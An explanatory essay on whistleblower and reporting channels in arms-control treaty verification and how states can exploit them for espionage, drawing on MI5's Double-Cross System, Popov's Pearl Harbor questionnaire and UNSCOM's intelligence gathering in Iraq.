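# Whistleblower channels in treaty verification as routes for espionage and counterintelligence

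## How treaty bodies receive reports, and where the process can be exploited

Many arms-control treaties rely on an international organisation, called a treaty body, to check whether member states comply. The best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of the work is routine. States declare what they hold, and inspectors count it. But a cheating state will leave anything forbidden out of its declaration, and the treaty body may then depend on someone else to tell it where to look.

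A reporting channel is any arrangement by which a person or a state can give a treaty body information about a possible violation. The sender is the source, and the state that allegedly broke the treaty is the accused state. Intelligence services have reason to take an interest in such a channel because inspectors enter places that spies cannot easily reach, hold files containing secrets from many countries, and receive reports from people whom their own government considers disloyal.

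### What inspectors see, and what else they work from

Inspectors may go only where an agreement with the state lets them. The IAEA (2015) describes its safeguards as technical measures for independently verifying a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material. Its inspectors measure material at declared sites, take samples and review surveillance footage. States that have also accepted an "additional protocol" must give the agency more information and access to more locations. Some treaties let a party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another state. The chemical weapons treaty is the main example. To make these visits acceptable to the inspected state, negotiators developed managed access, rules that let the state cover or withhold unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question.

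The fullest official account of how the IAEA handles incoming information is its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It divides the information into what the state itself provides, what the agency's own activities produce, and everything else, which means open sources (scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images) and third-party information. Third-party information is whatever a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state, including material from national intelligence. The agency called it a very small part of the whole, though sometimes an important one. By comparison, states' accounting reports alone came to around 700,000 entries a year. Some third-party information had lacked credibility and some had proved accurate. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International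 AI Governance*, credits the system's success to the constant comparison of these streams, which gives the agency a chance to catch an error or a lie in any one of them.

### Who may accuse

Existing arms-control treaties mostly take accusations from states and offer little protection to individuals. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is typical. Any member state may request an on-site inspection, although members should first try to clear the matter up by asking (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* commentary, the request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, a state's own technical means such as satellites, or both. These permitted grounds do not include an insider's letter. Some states objected even to the use of satellites, because the countries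 with the best ones could use them selectively.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) traces proposals for direct reporting by citizens from the physicist Leo Szilard in 1946 to Joseph Rotblat, who in 1992 proposed that treaties give citizens both a duty and a right to report their own state's violations. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" along these lines.

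*Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) worked through the practical objections to whistleblower schemes. Both superpowers severely punished disclosure of national-security information, and even if they repealed those laws, Portnoy doubted that anyone could shield an informant from less formal retaliation. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told a questioner in 1960 that he would sign such a scheme "at any time". Portnoy thought the only way to find out whether governments would accept one was to propose it. The IAEA accepts information from individuals, but that is a much smaller commitment than protecting them.

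### One report in six steps

Suppose an engineer at a metals plant writes to a nuclear treaty body. She says that a locked hall there has held machines for enriching uranium since March and that her government never declared them. The steps in this invented case broadly follow the IAEA's description of its own practice, though a real office would carry out several of them together.

Only the officials who open a letter should learn its contents, but a postal censor or network operator in the sender's country may already know that somebody wrote to Vienna. Portnoy considered ordinary international mail good enough, provided that test letters went out regularly from each country to expose tampering. Test letters would expose a government that blocks the mail, but they would be less useful against one that records the address on the envelope and lets the letter through.

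Specialists then assess whether the claim makes technical sense, whether the source could plausibly know it and whether it concerns the treaty at all. The IAEA keeps the material on a separate network and compartmentalizes it, so that staff see only what they need for their duties. Reviewing a report internally reveals nothing to its source. If the specialists write back, however, the engineer, or whoever is writing in the engineer's name, learns from their questions what the specialists do not yet know.

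The third step is to corroborate the report with evidence that does not depend on the same source. Two governments repeating the same defector's story do not corroborate each other. The specialists compare the letter with declarations, earlier inspection results and satellite images, and more people learn something about the report as they do so. In 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 commercial image suppliers, and a company that receives an order for new pictures of one plant can guess that someone is interested in it. A foreign government that the treaty body asks for help learns more. Portnoy's scheme went furthest, since it would have forwarded reports to a rival power, which would have used its spies and satellites to help decide which ones to pursue. He conceded that this might hand over lawful military secrets.

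Then the treaty body puts questions to the accused state. The IAEA always begins its follow-up this way, and it reported that in most cases the concern goes away. The accused state now knows it is under suspicion. It can often work out from the wording of the questions how much the treaty body knows, and perhaps how the body found out.

If inspectors are not satisfied with the answers, they ask to visit. They learn what is in the hall and, unavoidably, something about the rest of the plant. The plant's managers also learn from watching the inspectors, who reveal how precise their information was if they walk straight past six buildings to a particular door.

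In the last step, the treaty body reports to its members. At the IAEA, the director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. All the board members learn the finding and some of the evidence, though the engineer may never hear anything. Those members may include an ally of the accused state or the government that supplied the tip.

### Four ways to misuse the channel

A probing report is a false or partly true report sent to find out what the recipient already knows by watching how it reacts. A government with two secret halls could have a supposed defector describe one of them. If inspectors then ask about the other, the government learns that they have another source and roughly where to look for that person. This helps the cheating state, harms the other members, and puts the real informant in danger.

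A treaty body can defend against probing by reacting as little as possible. Portnoy reported that the European Commission on Human Rights had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the government concerned for comment. If a treaty body could filter reports at that rate, most probers would get no response. It probably could not, because officials can often dismiss a legal complaint on its face, whereas a claim about a locked hall may need outside checking. Portnoy also foresaw a cruder tactic, in which a violator floods the channel with false reports until its staff grow slow and inattentive.

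A provoked inspection is one that a state brings about, or uses, to collect intelligence unrelated to the treaty. The accusation need not be false, since a state that sincerely suspects one building may be just as interested in the radar next door. Any government with its own people on the team or access to the results can benefit. The inspected state loses secrets it was entitled to keep, and the treaty body loses credibility it will need the next time it asks to enter a sensitive site. A treaty's exposure depends partly on who carries out the inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that in treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other directly (58 of 61 mechanisms). Institutional bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the set. Using an international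 team puts some distance between the inspection and any one intelligence service, although the inspectors may still have ties to their home governments.

A state can also try to obtain the treaty body's files by recruiting an official, breaking into its computers or receiving a leak. The files can show a violator what the inspectors know and who told them. Their theft or leak can harm sources and the governments that supplied intelligence. It can also harm states that have done nothing wrong, because the files describe their lawful facilities in detail. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has complained of leaks of such material from the IAEA and called for much stronger protection.

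A security service can set up a false reporting channel, perhaps a website or a friendly contact, without involving the treaty body at all. Anyone who uses it reveals their willingness to report, and may go to prison. The treaty body may also lose reports, because potential informants who hear of the trick have reason to distrust the genuine channel. It will not know which reports it missed.

### The accused state's need for details

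The engineer's government can fairly ask exactly what it is accused of doing. If the treaty body asks only whether the country has any undeclared enrichment, the government can say no and end the exchange. If it instead asks about machines that arrived in one hall in March, the government can produce delivery records, let inspectors into the hall, or tell a lie that inspectors can check.

The accused state can also narrow down the source by counting the people who had access to the information. Suppose 400 people work at a plant, 60 hold passes for a particular hall, and nine were on shift when machines arrived there. A single question about the delivery cuts the anonymity set, the group of people who could have been the source as far as the state can tell, from 400 to nine. A security service can interview nine people in an afternoon. Disclosing evidence from technical sources can expose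 them too. A photograph shows how sharp the satellite's camera is, and a quotation from a telephone call reveals which line was tapped.

Intelligence services share material under the third-party rule, a custom that bars recipients from passing intelligence on without the provider's consent. A treaty body that accepts material on those terms may be convinced by a document it is not free to show. This secrecy protects honest sources, but it protects forgers equally well because the accused state cannot point out mistakes in a document it has not seen.

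*The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014), a commentary on the legal blog Arms Control Law, objected that the IAEA had never explained how it authenticates intelligence from governments or why anyone should trust it to do so. The agency's August 2014 document partly addressed this by describing expert assessment, restricted access and layers of internal review. These precautions are reasonable, but they all take place inside the agency, so an accused state still has to take the result on trust.

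Physical access raises the same difficulty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) adopts the argument of political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that access which shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses for an adversary to exploit later. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political challenge for some possible AI agreements.

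### Seven inspections or three

In the early 1960s, the suspicion that inspectors were spies held up the first serious attempt at a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors each year. It had once asked for as many as 20 visits. By April 1963, the West was asking for seven and Moscow was offering three. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev that month, in a letter preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

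Some of the gap came from confusion over what an American negotiator had said. Khrushchev believed the negotiator had mentioned two to four inspections, but the negotiator told Kennedy that he had said eight to ten. In a March 1963 letter, which appears in a State Department *Editorial Note*, Macmillan wondered about settling at around five.

Espionage concerns were harder to settle by compromise. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, so long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. He also admitted that a suspicious tremor might coincide with a highly sensitive defence installation, which he called a real problem. Moscow wanted to confine visits to earthquake zones, but Kennedy resisted because a tremor where earthquakes are rare is the most suspicious kind.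 Both positions made sense, but they were incompatible, because inspectors who can choose any tremor can also choose, to some extent, which part of the country to look at.

The American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had doubted since July 1962 that Khrushchev would allow more than one or two inspection visits a year. In a cable printed in another State Department *Editorial Note*, he described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but thought he probably cared more about hiding his relative weakness. If Thompson was right, the Soviet Union had something to lose from inspectors even if it never broke the test ban.

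On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer. The American envoy Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared Western assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon in the room alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Besides citing the fear of spying, he maintained that outside instruments could detect everything and that inspection was unnecessary. The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the parties did not need inspectors, but not underground. The 1996 treaty covers underground tests and includes on-site inspections, but those cannot begin until it enters into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have still not ratified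 it, according to the European Leadership Network (2026).

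## British double agents, 1940–1945: learning what an opponent knows from the questions it asks

Britain's handling of German spies in the Second World War is the best-documented case of using false informants to learn what an opponent knows. Under the Double-Cross System, MI5, the British security service, controlled the agents that Germany believed it had in Britain. Some had changed sides after their capture, and others had worked for the British from the start. They sent reports to Germany, and MI5 read the questions that Germany sent back.

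The main account comes from an insider. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, published a secret report that he had written in the summer of 1945 with the files at hand. He was an Oxford historian who had chaired the Twenty Committee, which decided what the agents could tell the Germans. (In Roman numerals twenty is XX, a double cross.)

A German controller sent an agent questions by wireless, in secret writing or at a meeting in a neutral city such as Lisbon. If the questions were about factories in Wolverhampton, the British case officer tried to send the agent or a substitute to look at the factories, so that the reply contained what a real spy could have seen. The committee's members approved the text before it was sent. Much of it had to be true to hold the enemy's confidence, and the committee's initial instructions, which HistoryNet quotes, were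 to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information" for that purpose.

The system is famous for helping to hide the plan for the Normandy landings in 1944, but deception came last in Masterman's list of seven aims. The fifth was to get evidence of the enemy's plans and intentions from the questions they asked. He reasoned that if the Germans meant to land in the south-west, they would not ask many questions about defences in the south-east. He considered it a clear sign that they had given up on landing if they stopped asking about beach defences altogether.

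### What the German questions gave away

By the autumn of 1942, the Germans had asked MI5's agents about 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges, and about 354 factories and firms. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, most of the airfield questions were about fighter bases. Once British bombers began attacking the Continent in 1941, the questions shifted to bomber bases.

Questions about food changed too. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked where Britain stored its food, which would matter to an invading army. By the spring of 1941 they were asking about rations, and whether people could buy the amounts shown on their ration cards. MI5 concluded that Germany no longer expected a quick victory and was relying on its blockade. A memorandum to the army's home command in August 1941 explained this reasoning, which agreed with what the command had already worked out from other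 evidence. That winter the Germans asked about both storage and rations. MI5 considered whether Germany might be planning an invasion for 1942, and decided that a tighter blockade was more likely. No invasion came, but the food questions alone could not have shown which plan Germany had.

Some questions showed what the Germans already knew. In February 1941 they asked one agent whether the arms firm Vickers had a factory at Hawarden, near Chester. In June they told another agent that the factory stood one kilometre north of the village of Broughton, and asked him where the underground part was. Together, the messages showed that the Germans had located the factory and believed part of it was underground. It was less clear when they had found out, because the two agents answered to different German offices and the second office may have known all along.

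MI5 therefore had to consider which German office was asking and which agent it was asking. The Hamburg office asked mostly about the air force, while the Oslo office asked about the weather in the north. One agent, a domestic servant, received questions about shop prices because the agent could report on little else. A change in the questions was most informative when the same office was writing to the same sort of agent.

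MI5 could also check the agents' standing independently. Secret sources, chiefly intercepted wireless messages, showed that the Germans were receiving the agents' reports and believed them. Even so, the British feared for years that Germany had other spies in Britain whom they had not found. This fear eased gradually. In one case, the Germans gave a double agent the name of their best and most secret man in the country, and he was also a double agent working for MI5.

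### Popov's questions about Pearl Harbor

The most disputed questionnaire went to Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav lawyer and businessman whom the British code-named Tricycle. When the Abwehr, German military intelligence, approached him in 1940, he told the British, who encouraged him to pretend to cooperate. By the summer of 1941 the Germans trusted him enough to send him to the United States to build a new spy network. He carried his instructions as microdots, photographs small enough to pass for full stops. He left Lisbon on 10 August, and by 19 August the British had copies of the instructions.

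About a third of the three-page questionnaire concerned Hawaii, particularly Pearl Harbor, the base of the American Pacific Fleet. On other subjects the Germans mostly asked for general information, such as monthly bomber production, but on Hawaii they wanted sketches of named airfields showing the hangars, workshops, bomb depots and fuel stores. They also asked how deep the water was at Pearl Harbor, how many anchorages it had and where the dry docks were. Japanese aircraft attacked the base on 7 December 1941.

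As with the Vickers factory, the wording shows how much the Germans had already learned. They knew that the Americans were building a new dry dock and dredging the harbour entrance. They had heard that the army kept its whole ammunition reserve inside Aliamanu crater, but did not know the crater's position. They also did not know whether Pan American's airport and Rodger's Airport were the same place.

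Masterman thought it was fair to deduce from the questionnaire that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States went to war, and that plans for the attack were well advanced by August. Popov went further in his memoirs, writing that he had "the right information to forestall the attack", a passage the novelist Graham Greene quoted in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. The historian Gordon Prange thought Popov's claim was overblown and attributed the questionnaire to the Abwehr's thoroughness.

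The questions about Hawaii do not mention Japan, a date or an air raid. Anyone planning a raid would have wanted the answers, but so would an intelligence service compiling a routine file on the main American base in the Pacific. To judge how strong a warning the questions were, one would need to know how often a service asks for so much detail when nobody is planning an attack. The questions about the rest of the country were vaguer, which supports Masterman's view to some extent because it suggests that somebody had a special interest in Hawaii, but it does not show what that interest was.

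Popov may have been able to offer more than the text of the questions. *Into the Lion's Mouth*, Foy's 2018 review of a Popov biography for the CIA's journal, connects the questions with Japanese interest in Britain's air raid on the Italian naval base at Taranto in November 1940. According to Foy, Popov's German contacts thought that Japan would attack the United States in a similar way. An American officer who heard that along with the questions would have had much more reason for alarm.

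Writers also disagree about who in Washington saw the questionnaire. Foy maintains that nobody passed a warning to the American military, and notes that none of the eight formal investigations of the Pearl Harbor attack mentions Popov. Popov's biographer Loftis, in *FBI Skullduggery*, holds that the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had the full text but sent President Roosevelt only a part about aircraft production and pilot training. Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan, in WhoWhatWhy's *Did the FBI Drop the Ball on Pearl Harbor?*, write that the bureau did share the questionnaire with Navy and Army intelligence, where nobody treated it as significant. Masterman put some of the blame on the British, who knew better than the Americans how much the Germans trusted Popov. He thought the British should have "risked a snub" and spelled out what the questions might mean.

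### From German spymasters to treaty inspectors

A state could probe a treaty body in the same way, though this is an inference from intelligence practice. The state's security service would take MI5's part, writing letters in the name of a defector or a worried engineer. An office in Vienna or The Hague would be in the Abwehr's position and would have to decide how to respond.

The security service would have an easier job than MI5 in one respect. The British were trying to work out what Germany planned to do. A government that writes to inspectors about its own secret hall already knows what is in it, and only wants to find out whether the inspectors know too.

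As in the example of the government with two secret halls, a follow-up question about a building that the letter never mentioned shows that the inspectors already knew of it. A request for coordinates suggests that they did not know of the site, because inspectors who have it on file have less need to ask, although careful ones might ask every informant. A sudden inspection suggests either that the letter matched other evidence or that the inspectors will act on a single letter, and it would help the government to know which.

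If nothing happens, the inspectors may have dismissed the letter or may be checking it quietly, but their silence can still be useful to the sender. MI5 once tried to interest the Germans in a new agent who supposedly worked in the British censorship office, where he would have seen other people's mail, but the Germans did not pursue the offer. Masterman counted the plan as a failure, but it helped convince MI5 that the Germans were making no real attempt to get information from the censors.

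That attempt was one of many that failed. The Germans rarely recruited people whom the British put in their way. Masterman's explanation was that an Abwehr officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on agents he had found himself. But a treaty body that invites reports from the public has to consider reports from strangers, so a planted informant would at least get a hearing.

However, he might not get many questions. The Abwehr had to tell its spies what to look for, and MI5 could compare the questions sent to many agents over several years. A treaty body need not reply. The state will also lack the check that MI5 had from intercepted wireless traffic, unless it has someone inside the organisation or can read the organisation's messages.

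The sender also has to give away some information. MI5 spent months or years building up its agents' reputations with true information, and the Twenty Committee weighed each release against what Britain might gain from it. A government hiding a weapons programme would have to tell the inspectors something true about it, or at least something they could not easily disprove. It could give away less by writing about a site with no weapons work, but it would then learn mainly how readily the inspectors act, and little about what they know of the programme.

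### How much a follow-up question reveals

An example with invented numbers shows how much a government could learn from one reaction. The government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that inspectors hold other evidence about one of its sites, so it sends them a probing report. It expects an 80 per cent chance that they will ask a specific follow-up question if they hold other evidence, and a 20 per cent chance if they do not.

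Imagine 100 such reports. In 50 cases the inspectors have other evidence, and they ask a follow-up in 40 of them. In the other 50 they have none, and they ask in 10. That makes 50 follow-ups, 40 of them from inspectors who hold evidence. A government that receives a follow-up should therefore raise its estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

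P(evidence | follow-up) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If no question comes, the government's estimate falls to 20 per cent, which in this example is as large a change as a question would cause.

The result depends on the starting estimate and on the ratio between the two response rates, here four to one. A government that started with an estimate of 10 per cent would raise it only to about 31 per cent after a follow-up. One that started at 50 per cent, sent a second report under another name and received a second follow-up would reach about 94 per cent. This last figure assumes that the first report did not affect the response to the second, but in a real office it probably would, because both would go into the same file.

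If the inspectors sent follow-up questions equally often with and without other evidence, a follow-up would reveal nothing and the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. Asking 80 per cent of the time in all cases would mean sending 30 extra questions for every 100 reports, all about sites on which they had no other evidence. Those questions would take up staff time, and specific questions are hard to write without specific knowledge. If the inspectors asked only 20 per cent of the time, they would have to drop 30 questions that they had good reason to ask. A common rate of 50 per cent would mean sending 15 unnecessary questions and dropping 15 worthwhile ones.

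The inspectors could narrow the gap without closing it. If they asked follow-up questions 60 per cent of the time when they had other evidence and 40 per cent of the time when they did not, they would change 20 decisions in every 100 instead of 30, and a follow-up would raise the government's estimate of the chance that they had other evidence only to 60 per cent. They would also have to keep the timing and wording alike, because asking equally often would not help much if questions backed by other evidence arrived in two days and the rest took two months.

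An office can adopt rules for handling follow-up questions, but it cannot apply them only to false reports, because it does not know which reports are false. Some honest informants would wait longer for a reply, and the office would never ask others the question that might have confirmed their story.

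## UN weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–1998: inspections used for spying, and a defector's evidence

In 1996, United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq arrived at guarded buildings without warning, recorded the radio messages that followed, and studied the recordings to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. The people sending those messages also protected President Saddam Hussein, so the recordings interested the United States, which wanted him removed from power. By March 1999, American officials had acknowledged keeping some of the material for themselves, and the press had reported a second eavesdropping operation that the inspectors apparently did not know about.

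### Borrowed analysts and a borrowed spy plane

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with any missile that could fly further than 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. The IAEA took the lead on nuclear weapons and UNSCOM on the rest. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, thought the work would take six months. He explained in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998) that everyone expected Iraq to trade its leftover weapons for the right to export oil.

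Iraq hid many of them instead. In 1991 the commander of a military base refused entry to a team under the American inspector David Kay, but let some of its members climb a water tower by the gate. From there they saw trucks leaving at the back. Inspectors chased the trucks and photographed their cargo of calutrons, giant magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqis fired over the inspectors' heads. In Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, Kay said he doubted he would ever have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

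The Washington Institute pointed out that UNSCOM could not collect such intelligence on its own and had to rely on what governments gave it. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew, but the UN employed nobody who could interpret the photographs. Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, joined in September 1991 to help set up an Information Assessment Unit. In an interview for Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he called the unit's name "Ekeus speak for an intelligence capability".

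Governments also supplied most of the staff. Ewen Buchanan, who joined UNSCOM in 1995, said in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that he was "provided", like most of his colleagues. UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, told TIME that 40 or more countries besides the United States had helped. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

UNSCOM tried to secure its inspectors' loyalty by making them sign a pledge never to reveal their findings to their own governments, according to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). Ritter thought it acceptable to have a CIA officer on a team as long as the officer worked for Ekeus while on it. Kay called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil". He expected that the longer it lasted, the more intelligence agencies would choose to use UNSCOM's access for their own missions, often for legitimate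 reasons.

The commission tried to avoid depending on a single government. Ritter was dissatisfied with the CIA's reading of the U-2 photographs, and from July 1995 he took the film to Israel, with Ekeus's permission and, he said, written American approval each time. Israeli analysts could tell from a picture of a building who worked there or what cargo had gone in. The Washington Post reporter Barton Gellman wrote that they got access to American imagery in return.

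The exchange produced results in late 1995, when an Israeli tip led UNSCOM's divers to dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes, guidance parts for long-range missiles, on the bed of the Tigris near Baghdad. But when Ritter planned to follow another shipment from the Jordanian border into Iraq to see where it went, the CIA confiscated the parts. The agency reportedly feared that Iraq would end up with them, and was also uneasy about Ritter's closeness to Israeli intelligence. UNSCOM was by then receiving intelligence from both the United States and Israel, but the United States could still overrule it on how to use Israeli information.

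### "Shake the Tree"

In July 1992, UNSCOM had what Ritter called very good intelligence that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in its Ministry of Agriculture. Iraq would not let the inspectors in, so they parked around the building and waited for the Security Council to back them, while growing crowds threw eggs and vegetables at their cars. They left after a man tried to stab one of them through a car window. When a team finally got inside weeks later, it found empty rooms. The intelligence may still have been right, since Iraq had had time to move the papers.

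UNSCOM therefore began to study how Iraq moved things. Ritter dated the first proposal for what became "Shake the Tree" to October 1994. Ekeus let him prepare it but did not authorise the inspections until a senior Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected in August 1995 and made Iraqi cheating hard to deny. Lynch's sources said the listening operation began in February 1996. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), a newsletter highly critical of the Clinton administration, dates the first of the new inspections to that March.

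Ritter's team began each inspection by arriving at a site unannounced. Iraqi security units reacted by delaying the inspectors, warning other sites and moving material. A U-2 overhead photographed any vehicles that left. The inspectors carried commercial scanners and digital tape recorders, and could soon map the radio frequencies the security units used.

The fullest account of what happened to the tapes is a Washington Post article by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas later reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*. UNSCOM had the tapes carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, who decoded and translated them. The messages included warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were on their way, and orders to hide things. UNSCOM learned from the intercepts how Iraq's concealment system worked, but could not use them to catch a particular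 truck, because the trucks had long gone by the time an inspector could read such an order.

According to TIME, the British grew tired of going through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Accounts differ on where the scanners came from. TIME, like Lippman and Gellman, wrote that Ritter had asked Israel for them, whereas Lynch named the United States as the supplier and Frontline named the CIA. More than one government may have provided equipment.

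### The same men guarded the weapons and the president

The units that hid Iraq's weapons, chiefly the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, also protected Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. An inspector recording those frequencies might pick up an order to move missile parts or the president's travel arrangements, and he could not know which until someone decoded the tape. Ekeus said he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Ritter told Lynch that when his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". That may be true of Ritter's team, but by then analysts in three governments had handled the tapes.

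Inspectors had good reasons to look into these units. In September 1997 the American biologist Diane Seaman arrived at an Iraqi food laboratory and went up the back stairs, where she met two men carrying briefcases. They tried to bar the door and run. Papers in the briefcases bore the letterhead of the Special Security Organization and mentioned *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium that Iraq had turned into a weapon. Ritter and Seaman set out that night for the organisation's offices, in the middle of Baghdad's presidential area. At an intersection, an Iraqi soldier loaded his rifle and aimed at Ritter's car, and the convoy got no further. The papers gave the inspectors grounds for the search, but seeing inside the building would also have been useful to someone planning to kill Saddam Hussein.

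Iraq protested throughout. After a series of stand-offs in June 1996, Ekeus negotiated special rules for access to sensitive sites. The Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* explains that he saw no other way to get Iraq to comply. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the 2003 war, records that the senior Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz was still writing to Ekeus a year later about inspections of places important to Iraq's "sovereignty or national security".

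An inspection in June 1996 gave Iraq reason to suspect that inspectors were helping to overthrow its government. Ritter told Frontline that the team included nine people from the CIA's covert-action branch, who handled its communications and logistics. The team was inspecting sites of the Special Republican Guard while the United States was encouraging a coup that depended on units of that force. Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot months before. An Iraqi official told Ritter that the inspectors were being used to support it, which Ritter angrily denied at the time. He later said that he had no direct evidence either way. The nine may have done only what UNSCOM asked of them, but Iraq could connect their presence on the team with what it knew of the plot.

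### Washington takes over the listening

By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders feared for the inspectors who carried the scanners, because an Iraqi search would have exposed them. In March 1998 the United States took control of the operation. According to TIME, officers from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic listening devices hidden in ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent what they picked up by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, at Fort Meade, Maryland.

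The new devices removed the danger to the inspectors but also took away most of UNSCOM's control. When inspectors carried the scanners, they chose what to record and kept the tapes. The new devices tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials suspected the NSA of working slowly on purpose to hide how good its system was.

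Washington also decided who at UNSCOM could see the results. Only Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, had access. The Americans excluded Ritter, who had started the programme, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. He maintained that Ekeus and Butler had authorised his contacts with Israel and that the American government had approved them.

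American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had passed on what was relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check whether they had also kept relevant material. At one point its staff were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. Such a visit could reassure them about the recordings they saw, but not about any that the NSA withheld.

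### The rigged camera relay

The second operation used different equipment, and its sponsors concealed it from UNSCOM. UNSCOM had installed video cameras at Iraqi factories that could make weapons. At first, someone had to drive to each site regularly to change the batteries and collect the tapes. UNSCOM wanted to watch the footage live in Baghdad, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relay stations to transmit it.

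The relays carried the pictures as promised, but the technicians who installed and maintained them were American intelligence operatives. The antennas they hid inside could pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The Washington Post reported this on 2 March 1999, citing American officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarised the report the same day and added that at least two more of the technicians running the camera system worked for the CIA. The eavesdropping had reportedly gone on for three years.

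Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, pointed to two critical differences between the relay antennas and the radio intercepts. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and they were meant to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. The American government had confirmed the radio intercepts but would not comment directly on the relay. A White House spokesman said only that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM.

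Ekeus, who was chairman when the Americans installed the relay, told Frontline that the operation was "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said that if it had happened, it was wrong because it endangered UNSCOM's claim to be doing only disarmament. Both men denied knowing about it. Their denials are plausible, because the US government supplied UNSCOM with both the equipment and the people who serviced it, and UNSCOM would have needed its own engineers to examine the inside of a relay.

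Ritter may have noticed the spying from inside UNSCOM. He said he once came across activity in Iraq that looked to him like American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's name, without the approval of its chairman, Ekeus. He took it to Duelfer, who by Ritter's account told him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum but did not tell Ekeus, explaining, "But I'm American, above all else." He would not confirm that he had found the relay antennas, and said he might have been mistaken about the whole thing. Even so, the episode shows a limit of the pledge that inspectors signed, which barred Ritter from telling his government about UNSCOM's findings but did not lead him to tell Ekeus what he thought his government was doing.

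### What Washington, Butler and Ritter said

The United States' legal defence was that UN resolutions asked member states to help UNSCOM, and UNSCOM had asked for help. Its practical defence was that anything else it learned was a by-product, and officials quoted in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* blamed Iraq for having the same institutions guard the weapons and the regime. A senior intelligence official asked TIME more bluntly whether American eavesdroppers were meant to stop listening whenever they overheard something useful.

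This defence is reasonable for the radio intercepts that Ekeus had approved and UNSCOM ran until March 1998. It is weaker after the takeover, when the NSA chose the frequencies. If the Post's account was right, the defence does not cover the relay at all, because nobody at UNSCOM had asked for hidden antennas.

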